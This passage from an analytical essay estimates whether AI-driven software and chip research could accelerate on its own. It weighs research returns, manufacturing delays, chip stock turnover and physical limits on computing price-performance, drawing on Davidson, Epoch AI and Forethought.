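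The calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI systems' results on many tests into one score. It runs as follows:

1. Software efficiency has been tripling each year, and so has research effort. The return to software research is therefore about 1.
2. By the usual relation between training compute and test results, tripling software efficiency raises the index by about seven points.
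3. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points would have to triple research effort. Each point would have to raise it by about 15%.
4. Reports from AI engineers suggest that each point has recently raised research productivity by about 9%. Seven points would then multiply it by 1.9.

On these figures, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs for self-sustaining acceleration. The paper notes that the 9% has been rising, and it doesn't rule out the loop becoming self-sustaining in the near future.

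The result depends heavily on the first step. The paper lists an estimate by Ho (2026) that the efficiency of the full range of AI software improves tenfold a year. If research effort had still only tripled, the return to research would be 2.1, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the measured 9% would exceed it. But research effort may have grown faster too, which would lower the estimated return and raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding systems internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

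The same formula applies to chips, because FLOP/$ and software efficiency both enter effective compute as multipliers. With constant spending on chips and an r of 5.2 instead of 1, each point on the index would have to raise the productivity of chip research by only 3%. With an r of 1.5, the required increase would be about 10%. The actual increase for chip research is unknown, and the 9% can't be used in its place because it comes from people who write AI software. Researchers could estimate it by surveying chip companies about how much more research a team gets done with each new AI system, counting the time the team spends waiting for equipment.

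### Which loop comes first

Most of these authors expect software to accelerate before chips do. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that AI software has probably been improving faster than the research effort behind it has grown. If so, AI systems that fully automated AI development could produce dramatically better ones within months, using existing chips.

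Chip research is harder to automate than software research because its tasks are more varied and much of it depends on specialists' knowledge and physical experiments. The case that software research will be automated first is stronger than the case that software progress would keep accelerating on its own, which Forethought gives even odds.

The order affects the forecast for chips. If software efficiency rose a hundredfold before AI took over chip research, the same computers could run a hundred times as many AI chip researchers at the start. With a λ of 1, no other bottlenecks and enough AI workers initially to match today's human effort, the 4.4 years in the first table would shrink to about two weeks. With a λ of 0.4, 11 years would shrink to about 21 months. These figures show that the early pace would depend more on software than on r, but neither is a realistic forecast, since a chip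 takes far longer than two weeks to make.

If software progress stalled instead, chips would matter more. Experiments on AI software use a lot of computing power, and a shortage of it is one of the main reasons to doubt the software loop. Cheaper chips would ease that shortage once factories had produced enough of them.

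## Manufacturing delays and physical limits

In Davidson's equation, research improves chips in the year it is done, and FLOP/$ can rise forever. In practice, improvements take years to reach customers, and physics and cost limit how high FLOP/$ can rise.

### From an idea to an installed chip

Suppose an Nvidia engineer thinks of a better way to arrange a GPU's arithmetic circuits, and an existing manufacturing process can make them. Engineers then describe the new chip in code, test the description in simulation, turn it into a physical layout and send that to a factory. The factory makes the first samples, and engineers check whether they work, a stage called bring-up. According to *Defying Moore*, a study of what AI chips gain from smaller transistors, all this typically takes about 18 months. The factory then has to make the chip in volume, and customers have to buy and install it.

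An idea for a better transistor takes longer to implement because engineers first have to develop a manufacturing process on test wafers, and then the factory needs new machines. If demand is high enough, the industry also needs new factories. All the durations below except the first come from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*.

| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
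| Design for an existing process, up to tested samples | 18 months |
| Purchase of tens of thousands of GPUs | 6 months |
| Construction of a data centre | 1–2 years |
| Refit of an existing factory | 2 years |
| Construction of a new leading-edge factory | 4–5 years |

Refitting a factory requires new machines, most of which come from ASML. They take 12 to 18 months to arrive, which is more than half of the refit time. For a new factory, construction takes about three years at TSMC's site in Arizona, and permits and preparation take up the rest of the project. Davidson had found estimates of two to five years for a new factory.

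Some of these steps can overlap. A company can design a chip while the factory installs its machines, and a customer can put up a building before the chips arrive. Even so, a design change takes at least two years to reach a data centre. A new manufacturing process takes about two and a half years after it is ready if an existing factory can be refitted, and about five if the industry has to build a new factory.

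Davidson's simulation uses a single one-year delay, meant as an average over improvements that need new factories and those that don't. By these figures, even a design change takes more than a year.

We can't estimate the length of the delay from the historical fit, because when research and FLOP/$ both grow steadily, shifting one series by two years leaves both growth rates unchanged, and r is still 5.2. The delay only matters when research speeds up, and it matters most when AI does the research.

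If AI has just replaced human chip researchers one for one, with an r of 5.2, a λ of 1 and no delay, the best design after four years would offer 18 times today's FLOP/$. In the equation, FLOP/$ would become infinite a few months later. If the AI researchers run on chips whose designs were finished two years earlier, the best design would offer 6 times today's FLOP/$ after four years and 44 times after six, compared with 3 times and 5 times if growth continued at the old 28% rate. With the delay, FLOP/$ never becomes infinite, because the research in any two-year period runs on chips designed in the period before.

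AI might also shorten the delays. Companies have already shortened some without much help from AI. xAI, for example, built its Colossus data centre, with over 100,000 GPUs, in 122 days. Epoch AI suggests that robots could speed up construction further but calls this very speculative. In *GATE review*, Greenblatt complained that he couldn't see how the GATE model accounts for AI possibly changing how fast the industry builds factories. This is an important gap. However, data centres are probably the easiest of these projects to speed up. In a sudden boom, the wait for factory machines could get longer, because ASML and its suppliers would have to expand their own factories first.

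### New chips in an old stock

The number of AI researchers depends on all the chips in use, and most of those are older models. Suppose a company spends the same amount on chips every year and keeps each chip for four years. It then switches all its purchases to a new model with twice the FLOP/$. After a year, a quarter of its spending is in new chips, so its total computation is 25% higher than it would have been with the old model. Computation doubles only after four years, when the last old chip is retired.

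| Years since the new model | Gain with steady spending | Gain if spending doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 53% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% |
| 3 | 75% | 93% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

The right-hand column is closer to recent conditions, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing stock has been growing about 2.2-fold a year. In a boom most chips are new, so a better design spreads quickly. If spending levelled off, a better design would take longer to have its full effect.

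Both columns are based on the assumption that factories can supply as many of the new chips as customers want. The *Takeoff speeds report* adds each year's purchases to the existing stock in the same way, but leaves out the price rises that a shortage would cause. Higher prices would lower the FLOP/$ that customers get, however good the design.

### How small transistors can get

In 2022, Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* estimated when GPUs would stop getting faster. In its data on 1,948 GPUs, transistor size and the number of cores, the units that do the arithmetic, explained nearly all past progress. The forecast extended both trends until they reached a limit. It had transistors shrinking until they reached a minimum size at or before 0.7 nanometres, roughly the size of a silicon atom. After that, designers could add cores only by using fewer transistors per core, which also has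 a limit.

The median dates for the two limits were 2030 and 2033. GPUs would level off between 2027 and 2035 at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, excluding tensor cores.

Nvidia's GB300 of 2025, at 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s, was already close to the bottom of the forecast's range for the ceiling, 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s. Ordinary 32-bit speed grew about 22% a year between the P100 and the GB300. At that pace, GPUs would pass 10^14 around 2026 and 10^15 around 2036. The forecast has neither failed nor been confirmed, since it allows a tenfold range for the ceiling and an eight-year range for the date.

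Epoch AI's forecast has little bearing on AI because it excludes 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores. On that measure, an H100 performs almost 10^15 operations a second, which matches the top of the predicted range. The forecast also leaves out chips with stacked layers and doesn't model heat separately.

The forecast's ceiling for price-performance was 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP/$, which looks like a mistake. A GPU running at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s does about 10^22 to 10^23 operations in three years, but it costs far more than a dollar. At $10,000 a chip, the ceiling would be 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP/$.

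### Cost and data movement

Shrinking transistors used to make them much cheaper. The industry names manufacturing processes in nanometres, though the numbers no longer match the size of anything on the chip. *Defying Moore* estimates that moving from 12nm to 7nm cut the cost of a transistor by 38%, moving to 5nm cut it by another 16%, and moving to 3nm cut it by only 4%. Each process packs transistors more tightly, but a finished wafer costs an estimated 2.6 times as much at 3nm as at 12nm. If this trend continues, shrinking transistors will stop lowering their cost well before they are the size of an atom.

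Shrinking transistors also speeds up AI less than the number of transistors suggests. *Defying Moore* divides an AI program's work by what limits its speed: arithmetic, memory bandwidth or waiting time. For a typical language model on a large chip, arithmetic takes 64% of the time, memory 26% and waiting 10%. Going from 12nm to 3nm makes the arithmetic 14.5 times as fast but leaves memory bandwidth unchanged. Because the memory part takes as long as before, the whole job can't run four times as fast. *Defying Moore* estimates a 2.9-fold gain at best, while the traditional reading of Moore's Law would predict an eightfold gain.

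The study then argues that designers can make up for this. It reports that a 12nm chip specialised for AI would outperform Nvidia's A100 and H100, which use newer processes. Such a chip could be made without waiting for a new factory, but the result comes from simulations, and specialisation has its own limits.

A language model writing for a single user does only about one operation on each byte it fetches from memory. By the figures in *System Assumptions*, an H100 can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to fetch a byte, so it runs at roughly 0.3% of its peak. Developers avoid most of this waste by serving many users at once, and they could do the same when running thousands of AI researchers. But a tenfold rise in peak FLOP/$ won't let them run ten times as many AI researchers unless memory keeps up.

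### Energy and heat

The cost of computation also includes electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour it uses about $3,100 of electricity in five years of continuous running. That is less than a tenth of the $40,000 that *GATE* assumes for the chip. If the chip cost per operation fell a hundredfold but the energy per operation stayed the same, electricity would cost nearly eight times as much as the chips. In the long run, FLOP/$ can't rise much unless the energy per operation falls.

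Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how far it can fall. CMOS is the kind of transistor circuit in nearly all of today's chips. Their calculation starts from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum on the heat released when a computer erases one bit of information:

1. A transistor that switches reliably needs 10 to 100 times the Landauer minimum. They allow a range of 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules per switch.
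2. Multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes at least 30 switches, and perhaps 3,000 once the control circuits are included.
3. Together these give between 3 × 10^14 and 10^18 operations per joule, with a midpoint of about 2 × 10^16.
4. Charging the wires between transistors also takes energy, and idle transistors leak. Including both lowers the central estimate to 4.7 × 10^15.

That is about 200 times the efficiency of chips in 2023. The estimate is uncertain by a factor of about five in either direction.

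Wires and memory already use much of the energy. In the figures that Ho and colleagues collected, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules, while fetching one bit from memory takes 5. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore uses more than 500 times as much energy as the operation itself.

Nearly all of this energy turns into heat, which the chip has to get rid of. Stacking layers of transistors would fit more of them into the same area, but the heat from the inner layers would have to escape through the outer ones. Stacking therefore helps memory, which runs relatively cool, more than it helps arithmetic.

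### How soon the ceilings would bind

Forecasters' estimates of the remaining room for improvement range from a hundredfold to a millionfold. According to Epoch AI, Cotra argued in 2020 that the price of computation would level off after improving about a millionfold. Her estimate included gains from specialised designs and economic efficiency as well as smaller transistors. Forethought estimated in 2025 that current kinds of chip could improve about a hundredfold, or about a millionfold if the technology approached Landauer's limit.

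The ceiling in *GATE*, 100,000 times the starting value, is based on work by Ho and colleagues. Epoch AI multiplied their figure for operations per joule by the joules a dollar would buy if electricity became ten times cheaper, then spread the result over ten years. But it used the figure for 4-bit operations, while its starting value is the H100's 16-bit speed. By Epoch AI's own conversion, 16-bit operations take about 16 times as much energy as 4-bit ones. Using 16-bit numbers throughout, the ceiling would be about 10,000 times the starting value.

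The table shows when Davidson's rule would reach each ceiling if r stayed at 5.2. In one column, cumulative research keeps growing at 5% a year, so FLOP/$ grows at 26%. In the last column, annual spending starts growing at 17%, as Davidson expected after the "wake up".

| Estimate | Room left | Growth in cumulative research to use it up | Years at the old pace | Years after the "wake up" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
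| Forethought, current kind of chip | 100-fold | 2.4-fold | 18 | 10 |
| Ho and colleagues, energy only | 200-fold | 2.8-fold | 20 | 11 |
| *GATE* | 100,000-fold | 9-fold | 44 | 20 |
| Cotra | 1,000,000-fold | 14-fold | 53 | 23 |
| Forethought, near Landauer's limit | 1,000,000-fold | 14-fold | 53 | 23 |

Each estimate is relative to the chips available when it was made. Under the rule, chips improving at the old pace would reach Forethought's estimated limit of a hundredfold gain around 2043 and Cotra's of a millionfold gain around 2073. If AI did all the research with a λ of 1 and no delays, chips would reach all of these limits in less than four and a half years.

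The low estimate leaves room for a hundredfold improvement, or 6.6 doublings of FLOP/$. At the historical rate of 5.2 doublings per doubling of cumulative research, that room would be used up after research doubled slightly more than once. If there is room for a millionfold improvement, the historical rate could continue for nearly four doublings of research.

### An r that falls to zero

Davidson expected chip progress to slow before reaching the physical limit. In his simulation, r falls by the same amount for every tenfold gain in FLOP/$ and reaches zero at the limit. If r is 5.2 today and there is room for a millionfold improvement, r drops by 0.87 with each tenfold gain and halves after a thousandfold gain. If there is room for only a hundredfold improvement, r halves after a tenfold gain.

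| Cumulative research | Gain with no limit | Gain with a millionfold ceiling | Gain with a hundredfold ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 37-fold | 24-fold | 12-fold |
| Quadruples | 1,400-fold | 280-fold | 38-fold |
| Grows 16-fold | 1.8 million-fold | 7,700-fold | 82-fold |

Even the distant ceiling makes a large difference once research has quadrupled. The *Takeoff speeds report* nevertheless found that physical limits hardly affect its simulation's results if they are at least 10^25 FLOP/$. At Davidson's rental price for the A100, a millionfold improvement would reach only 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP/$, so this finding doesn't cover Cotra's ceiling or a lower, hundredfold one.

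A falling r would also end the acceleration that AI researchers could bring. If labour makes up 60% of chip research, the chip loop needs an r above about 1.7 to speed up by itself. r would fall below that level after a 23-fold gain with a hundredfold ceiling, or after a gain of about 12,000-fold with a millionfold ceiling.

Past data are a weak guide to how fast r will fall. Davidson's estimates of r fell from 7.1 for 1970–2008 to 5.2 for GPUs, while FLOP/$ rose by roughly six orders of magnitude between the midpoints of the two periods. So r fell by only about 0.3 per tenfold gain, much more slowly than either ceiling implies. But two periods can't establish a trend, and returns could worsen faster near a limit.

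### Could a new kind of computer restart progress?

Davidson responds to worries about physical limits by saying that a different way of computing could take over. He didn't study the candidates in detail, but he points out that progress in a new paradigm might be faster than in the old one.

Reversible computing would raise the ceilings more than any other candidate. An ordinary chip turns the energy stored in a transistor into heat whenever the transistor switches. A reversible chip would recover most of that energy and avoid erasing information, so Landauer's minimum would no longer apply to most of its work. Forethought thinks reversible computing could conceivably bring more than a millionfold improvement. Ho and colleagues left it out of their estimate because it would require substantially redesigned chips.

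The argument is reasonable, but it undermines the use of 5.2. Davidson measured r on silicon chips, and nobody knows what a doubling of research would achieve in a technology with no commercial history. The doubling could produce more than 5.2 doublings, because researchers would find the easy improvements first, or it could produce nothing for many years.

A record-breaking transistor in a laboratory would be weak evidence that a replacement is coming. Epoch AI gave little weight to experimental transistors a single atom thick because it expected reliability problems to keep them out of mass production. A complete chip that ran an ordinary AI system at a lower cost than the best GPU, including memory and cooling, would be much stronger evidence. A second generation that was clearly better than the first would provide the first data for estimating r for the new technology.

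If the "wake up" began in 2026 and today's kind of chip could still improve a hundredfold, it would reach that limit by about 2036 under Davidson's rule. A new factory takes four to five years to build, and its chips need another year or two to make up most of those in use. A replacement technology would therefore have to be ready for mass production by about 2030 to take over in time.
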